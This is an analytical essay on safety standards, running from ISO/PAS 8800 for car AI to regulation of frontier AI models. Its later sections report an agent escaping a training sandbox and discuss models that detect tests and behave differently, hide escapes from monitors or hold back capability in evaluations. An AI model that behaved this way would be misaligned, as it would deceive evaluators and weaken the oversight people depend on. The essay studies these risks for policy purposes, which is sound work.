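A detector that finds pedestrians in 90% of images may not be good enough. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to recognise, perhaps because of what they are carrying, and the detector misses those pedestrians in 90% of images.

| Pedestrians | Share of all pedestrians | Missed in one image | Missed in all five images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to recognise | 1% | 90% | 59% |
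| Others | 99% | 9.2% | 0.0007% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 0.59% |

The detector still meets the 90% figure, but it misses one pedestrian in 170, about 590 times the allowed rate. Successive images show the same person in the same clothes and light, so whatever causes a miss in one image will probably cause a miss in the next. Waiting for ten images would hardly help, since the detector would still miss about one pedestrian in 290.

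A better requirement would limit the failure rate per encounter and set separate limits for groups that may be hard to recognise. It would also require more test data. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 encounters without a failure, and five images of the same person count as only one encounter.

The PAS also covers architecture, meaning how the AI fits with other components. The car could have a second detector that uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light. To meet the target, the lidar would have to miss no more than one in 590 of the pedestrians the camera misses. But the two might well miss the same people. Uber's car had lidar, radar and cameras, and the system still did not classify the woman correctly. A simple backup that brakes for any solid object in the lane would not depend on classification, but it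 would probably brake unnecessarily more often.

### Data, argument and operation

ISO/PAS 8800 treats data as potentially unsafe and gives each dataset its own lifecycle, from safety analysis through design and checking to maintenance. Suppose a test set contains 100,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 are pushing bicycles. A detector that misses all 100 can still find 99.9% of the pedestrians, so the team must decide in advance which groups to include and count separately. Wrong labels can also be dangerous. If labellers mark someone pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, the car may predict that the person will ride along the lane.

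The assurance argument connects this work to the claim that the AI system is safe enough. An annex gives an example for supervised learning, which trains on labelled data. ISO's August 2024 draft included "assurance claim points", places in the argument where the developer has to justify an assumption, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. For the pedestrian detector, one of these could be the assumption that successive images are independent. An assessor would know where to look, though the method doesn't ensure that anyone will question that assumption.

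After release, the developer must collect data from the road, reassess the risk and review the safety argument. A retrained model is validated and approved again before it goes into cars. This resembles the FDA's change plans, but the PAS does not require a regulator to approve the plan.

### How far a car must drive

Carmakers would not need such detailed arguments about components if they could show by driving that the whole car was safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far that would take. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula for testing software without a failure, with miles in place of hours, gives the distance, n, that self-driving cars would need for 95% confidence that their rate is lower:

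n = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover about 274 million miles. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. But that calculation allows no deaths. According to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a car travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025, including an empty Waymo, and a man died. The Waymo was waiting at a red light and was not to blame, but the human death rate counts deaths regardless of blame, so a like-for-like count has to include this one.

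| Deaths in crashes involving the fleet | Miles needed for 95% confidence in a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

If this was the only death, Waymo had covered about 62% of the distance it needed. The test is somewhat too strict, because the human rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, while Waymo's count includes any fatal crash that involves one of its cars. Another death came in August, after the June cut-off, when a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

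The evidence on injuries is much stronger because they are more common than deaths. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. Safe Home Alabama's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only those that people would normally report to the police. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of the more serious crashes and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. A company with so few serious crashes is unlikely to have a higher death rate than human drivers, although the data on deaths alone can't yet show this.

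All these figures combine many versions of the software. Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that the RAND calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. If one version drives 20 million miles without a death before the next replaces it, those miles rule out only death rates above 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Miles driven by earlier versions count towards a new version only if there is good reason to think the new one is no worse than they were.

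Updates do not always work as intended. Waymo's cars had been driving past stopped school buses, and the company finished installing a correction in November 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query…*, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry a year later into whether the correction had worked, and said most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction. Waymo had reported no collisions from the problem, so it would not have appeared in crash records.

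### Early use and criticism

Researchers have begun to try out ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applied it together with ISO 26262 to a model that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. The researchers did not need ISO 21448, because the system has no complex sensors. Estimating charge is an easier case than detecting pedestrians, since engineers can measure the true charge in a laboratory and compare it with the estimate. The study shows that a team can follow ISO/PAS 8800, but not whether a carmaker would change a design because of it.

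*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the PAS for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that the older standards do not provide such rates for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. The calculation in the pedestrian example began with a limit of one miss in 100,000, and the PAS gives no method for setting that limit. This is a serious gap, because a developer can meet a badly chosen target and still present a coherent safety argument.

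Some carmakers want to use language models in vehicles, but *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the PAS incomplete for this purpose, with only a few short sections on value alignment (making a model act as people intend). In ISO's 2024 draft, the "Alignment of intention" section took up about a page. A carmaker that buys a language model from another company also depends on that company for evidence about how the model behaves.

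### Prospects for a full standard

ISO/PAS 8800 clearly meets two of the six conditions that seemed to help earlier revisions. It adds to the older concepts without displacing them, and it is a trial document. The Tempe crash also closely fits the concept of functional insufficiency, although that supports ISO 21448 more directly than the PAS. Methods and data are only partly ready. Engineers can measure a detector's errors on a test set, but they have no agreed way to show that the test set resembles real road conditions.

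The PAS does worse on the other two conditions. It has no legal force of its own, and carmakers have many other documents to follow. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists more than thirty vehicle and machinery drafts that committees were working on. An assessor can check that a developer has written an assurance argument and analysed its datasets, but has few fixed limits to judge that work against. The UK Ministry of Defence had the same difficulty with safety cases.

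Carmakers will probably adopt the PAS because it requires them to give up little. Whether it changes what they build will depend more on how hard assessors and customers press them.

ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as "to be revised". Under the six-year limit for a PAS, ISO must convert it to a full standard or withdraw it by the end of 2030. ISO 21448 took about three and a half years to go from PAS to full standard, and at the same pace a full ISO 8800 would appear in mid-2028. The committee could make compliance easier to check by adding error limits for common functions such as pedestrian detection. But a full standard needs more votes than a PAS, and countries whose carmakers would miss those limits would have a reason to vote against it.

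## Frontier AI models: which concepts of safety still apply

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that an AI system has a particular task in a car, such as finding pedestrians, and that engineers can work out what happens if it does it badly. A *frontier model*, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available, has no single task. One customer uses it to draft contracts, another lets it run programs unsupervised, and the developer trains it without knowing about either use. Legislators and AI companies have still borrowed many of their ideas from older safety standards, and some of those ideas fit frontier models much better than others.

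### The norms in late 2026

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The developer must then assess and reduce that risk. One way to comply is to follow a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer writes a risk framework, decides in advance what risks it will accept, evaluates the model, and reports to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026 by fining a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or ordering it to withdraw a model.

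The Act also relies on harmonised European standards, mainly for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants. CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline for these standards and were still working on them in November 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for most systems. Frontier models have no harmonised standard, so the code serves in place of one.

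California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs and mostly requires disclosure. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, developers must publicly report a model's capabilities, intended uses and risks, and those with large revenues must also publish safety frameworks. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

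*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies know the most about the technology, so the law lets them design their own risk management, while the state checks their claims and collects evidence for later laws. The checking is still limited, since California does not require an outside audit or set a standard that a frontier model must meet before release (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

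Company frameworks are older than these laws. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, according to Open Philanthropy. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer using such a framework names in advance the capabilities that would create intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds make biological weapons. The developer links its decisions about a model to tests for those capabilities.

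| Norm | Who decides what is safe enough | Does it bind developers? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | The developer, subject to the AI Office | It is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding | In use; the law has been enforceable since August |
| European AI standards | CEN and CENELEC | No, but compliance will bring a presumption of conformity | Late and unfinished |
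| SB 53 | The developer | Yes, including the duty to follow its own framework | In force; the governor has recommended stricter rules |
| Company frameworks | The developer | Only where a law requires it | In use; companies can revise them |

### Intended use

Most of the methods in earlier sections start from what a system is for. A safety integrity level belongs to a safety function, and the FDA approves a device for an intended use. A frontier model can take on a new use when someone types a different request, without any change to the model. SB 53 still requires developers to publish intended uses, but the list does little to limit what people do with the model.

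The EU code starts from harms instead. Every signatory must examine four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; serious cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people; and loss of human control over the model. The developer then works back from each harm to the capabilities a model would need for it to occur, much as a reactor analyst builds a fault tree from a system's failure. This makes the analysis manageable, but a harm that nobody thinks to list is not analyzed. The code also requires developers to look for further risks.

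Some critics think that assessors cannot meaningfully evaluate the safety of a model without a defined use. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that assessors should first define the setting in which a system will operate, as carmakers do for automated driving. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a fraudulent email can look exactly like an ordinary one, so a model asked to write it has no information about what the sender will do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more of the defences where the harm occurs, such as in email filters.

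That argument is strong for fraud but weaker for a model that acts by itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. No customer was involved, so defining the customer's use would not have helped. The concept of intended use therefore still works for a product built on a model, such as a program that summarises X-ray reports, but not for the model itself, which can be dangerous before anyone buys it.

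### A model that may recognise the test

Engineers normally assume that a system behaves in a test as it will in use. Volkswagen deliberately broke that assumption. In 2015 it admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could detect an official emissions test and reduce emissions during it. European regulators responded by adding road tests.

The same problem can arise in frontier models without anyone programming it, because a model may detect that it is being tested. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as expecting it to increase further in coming models.

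Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of cases, and testers run 3,000 cases without seeing any dangerous behaviour. By the formula for failure-free testing, they can claim with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous behaviour is below about one in 1,000. But if the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the other 4% of cases, or 120, show how it behaves when it does not. For those situations, the testers can rule out only rates above about one in 40 at the same confidence. To get back to one in 1,000, they would need to run 75,000 cases of the same kind, 25 times as many.

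A model can suspect that it is being tested and still act as it would have otherwise. Researchers can check whether the suspicion changes its behaviour by suppressing the internal signals that accompany it. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour became somewhat more common. The size of the effect in one model doesn't reliably predict its size in another, so developers would have to repeat the experiment for each.

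Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, which describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents. Evaluation awareness mainly weakens the audits. Monitoring real use is like testing a car on the road, but it finds a dangerous model only after the model is running, which may be too late to prevent irreversible harm.

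### Compute, capability or perplexity

Nobody can measure a model's danger directly, so lawmakers and companies use proxies, as the NRC uses core damage frequency in place of deaths. Engineers could trace the steps from a damaged core to a dose of radiation, but the link between the proxy and the harm is much less certain for AI models.

**Training compute** is the simplest stand-in. A developer can calculate it before training starts and so know early whether a law will apply. But developers keep getting more from the same compute. If their methods improve threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOPs to train today will take only 10²⁵ in about two years, and a fixed legal threshold will no longer cover it.

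This has already happened to some extent. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, including some that advanced the frontier. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026), McCandlish also said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵ FLOPs. On the assumption above, that threshold would restore the original coverage for about two years. The disclosure covers only "most" models, and a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the largest ones may still exceed 10²⁶.

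Capability thresholds are closer to the harm, but a developer can test for them only once a model exists. The Frontier Model Forum describes one kind of test, in which novices attempt a simulated task with or without access to a model. Suppose 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 10 of 50 succeed with it. The increase is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to +24, so the trial shows neither that the model helps nor that it is safe. A company that wants to release the model needs evidence that the true increase is small, which requires a much larger trial.

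Companies usually justify a release by arguing that the risk is no higher than some upper bound, for example by pointing to a benchmark that the model fails. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that these benchmarks are running out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), a study by the evaluation group METR, found that the abilities that matter for automating AI research were also getting harder to measure.

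**Perplexity** measures how well a model predicts text. Developers begin by pretraining a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. If the model typically gives the correct token a one in four chance, its perplexity is 4, and lower is better. *Pretraining loss* is the logarithm of perplexity.

In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity fell to about 0.68 to 0.7. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea of limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would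 check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the word "unpredictable" a one-in-eight chance. The first treats it as one token, so its loss is ln 8, or 2.08. The second splits it into three tokens and gives each a one-in-two chance, so its loss per token is ln 2, or 0.69. Their predictions are equally good, but the second seems much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of test texts would fix this.

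Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main drawback is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

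| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries that capping only pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

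These figures show that perplexity is a poor measure of how dangerous a finished model is, but a limit on perplexity might still slow development. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that, among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov does not assume, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

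*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports such a limit but raises several objections to it. A company could cheat by training a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to every text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies could also save up better training methods during a pause and use them all at once when it ended.

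Kaplan would replace the single cap with three measures: a score for the finished model's capability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest using compute differently, by limiting how much of it a company devotes to improving capabilities at any stage of training.

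Part of this disagreement comes from using one measure for several purposes. Compute is still useful for deciding early which companies a law covers, as long as someone keeps lowering the threshold. Deciding which safeguards a particular model needs requires capability tests, even though they are imperfect. Perplexity is better suited to tracking how fast pretraining is advancing.

### A limit on harm without a limit on risk

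SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These thresholds specify how large a harm must be to count, but not what probability of such a harm is acceptable. The EU code requires developers to define how much risk they will accept, but does not give them a number.

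The NRC's 1986 safety goals show what a numerical limit for AI might look like. They imply that a reactor accident may add at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year to a neighbour's chance of dying. If an AI accident killed everyone, each person's added risk would equal the frequency of the accident, so the same limit would allow one such accident every two million years on average. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. Spread evenly, that is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, a thousand times the limit.

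The comparison shows how far apart the two fields are, but it can't be used to license a model. The 5% is an opinion, like the Atomic Energy Commission's early poll on reactor accidents, and it covers the whole industry and includes outcomes other than extinction. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a more cautious use of numbers. A company would state how much risk it accepts and use that to help set its capability thresholds. It would then base its decisions mainly on those thresholds, because risk estimates are too unreliable to use alone. In nuclear regulation, this approach is called risk-informed rather than risk-based.

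Who should set the limit on risk remains an open question. The NRC, a public body, chose its 0.1% figure after a trial and public comment, whereas an AI company that sets its own limit is choosing how much risk other people will bear.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for an AI agent

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) applies the nuclear industry's method to general-purpose AI models. Assessors trace pathways from a model's abilities to harm, rate the likelihood and severity of each in broad bands, and record their evidence and assumptions.

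A simplified case with invented numbers shows the logic. A company runs a million agent tasks a year. In one task in 10,000 the agent tries to get out of its sandbox, the sandbox fails in one attempt in 50, and the monitoring system misses one escape in 10:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 0.2 undetected escapes per year

That is one missed escape every five years. But this holds only if the monitor detects agents that have broken out as reliably as any others. An agent skilled enough to escape may also be better at hiding it. If the monitor misses half the escapes, it misses one a year. The danger is greater if the monitor is a copy of the same model, since the two may share blind spots, as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

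The agents are not independent of each other either. If one finds a flaw in the sandbox, thousands of copies may find it the same week. The company could go years without an escape and then have dozens at once, even if the average rate stayed the same.

Sceptics say that such inputs are guesses. Reactor analysts had records of pumps and valves that stayed in service for decades, whereas AI companies replace their models within months, so data on the old model may not apply to the new one. A person trying to misuse a model also looks for the weakest safeguard, so an average failure rate is misleading. The best reply is that the early reactor study was useful even though its total was also wrong, because it showed that small leaks needed attention. In the example, the analysis shows that engineers should check whether the monitor and the agent share weaknesses, which they can do without trusting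 the 0.2.

### A safety case for a model

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes how a safety case for a model might work. A developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it can be trusted not to try. For still more capable models, a fourth argument would rely on the judgement of AI advisers that had been shown to be trustworthy.

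Suppose a developer claims that its model would not enable a novice to break into a power company's network. Its argument that the model lacks this ability might have four parts.

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cover every step of an attack | Experts compare the tests with past attacks | The model finds a route that no human attacker has used |
| The model fails at an essential step | Repeated trials | Attackers get that step from another tool |
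| The testers drew out the model's full ability | A separate team tries better prompts and tools | Customers discover a better method after release |
| The model did not hold back | Comparison with a version that the team has trained on the tasks | The training fails to bring out the hidden ability |

The argument no longer works once a model can do all the steps. The developer must then show that safeguards would hold, by testing them against people trying to get round them. Showing that the model can be trusted is harder still, because that depends on behaviour that is difficult to observe when the model can tell it is being evaluated.

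Larsen and colleagues consider a promise to write a viable safety case easier to game than a limit on perplexity, because perplexity is at least a concrete number. The Nimrod review lends this view some support, since BAE Systems and its adviser had both treated a safety case as paperwork. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to "red-team" safety cases, which means having another team look for flaws. Similarly, the UK Ministry of Defence now requires contractors to provide counter-evidence. Red-teaming would help most if the other team could stop the release, as a nuclear inspector can refuse a licence.

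### Whether the engineering comparison misleads

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a more basic objection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that developers grow AI models instead of crafting them. A reactor engineer knows why each part is there, but nobody can explain in similar detail why a model behaves as it does. Engineers also learned to build safe reactors and aircraft partly through accidents, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would survive to improve the standards if a superintelligent system escaped human control.

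The first point is largely right about today's models, and it rules out assurance based on reviewing a design line by line. Downer's explanation of airline safety makes the comparison look worse, because his explanation depends on designs changing slowly, while AI companies make large changes several times a year.

The second objection holds for the worst accident but not for smaller ones, which can give warning of it. METR has investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, much as a transport safety board would examine a crash. Such investigations can identify which barriers failed, but they can't establish that the same barriers would hold against a much more capable model. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on experience alone. It is a weaker reason to discard the engineering methods, because independent barriers and a search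 for contrary evidence are still useful when nobody fully understands the system.

### Access, compulsion and the other conditions

Of the six conditions that seemed to help earlier revisions, the norms for frontier models best meet the condition of adding to what exists. The EU code and SB 53 replaced no established method, and companies could keep frameworks they had already written. SB 53 is also partly a trial, since one of its purposes is to gather evidence. The recent escapes are the kind of accident that a concept had already explained, because the EU code listed loss of control in July 2025.

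The methods for assessing frontier AI models are not ready. Tests for dangerous capabilities are becoming less informative just as governments start to depend on them, and there is no agreed rule for how much evidence a safety case needs.

Assessors can easily check that a company has published a framework, but judging whether its safeguards work requires access to unreleased models and internal records. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. METR has published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Such access still depends on the company's consent. California's law on independent verifiers, SB 813, lets developers decide whether to use one. According to Moses, the criteria for approving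 verifiers are due in May 2027, and a registry of AI auditors, under a separate law, starts in 2029.

The power to compel developers is uneven. The Commission can order a model off the European market, but an agent can escape from a laboratory before its developer tries to sell it. Under SB 53, California can punish a developer for ignoring its own framework but not for writing a weak one. The limits OpenAI proposes are voluntary, so they would not bind a company that refused to join.

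OpenAI nevertheless paused training in September, and Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in November. These actions count for more than a published framework, but each company chose when to stop and when to start again.

California may take some of that choice away. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards. They also call for independent testing during training and before release, and for powers to shut down a dangerous model and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations are not law, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that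 Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. Moses notes that most California bills take effect the following January, so new requirements would probably not apply until 2028 without a two-thirds vote for urgency or some other faster route.
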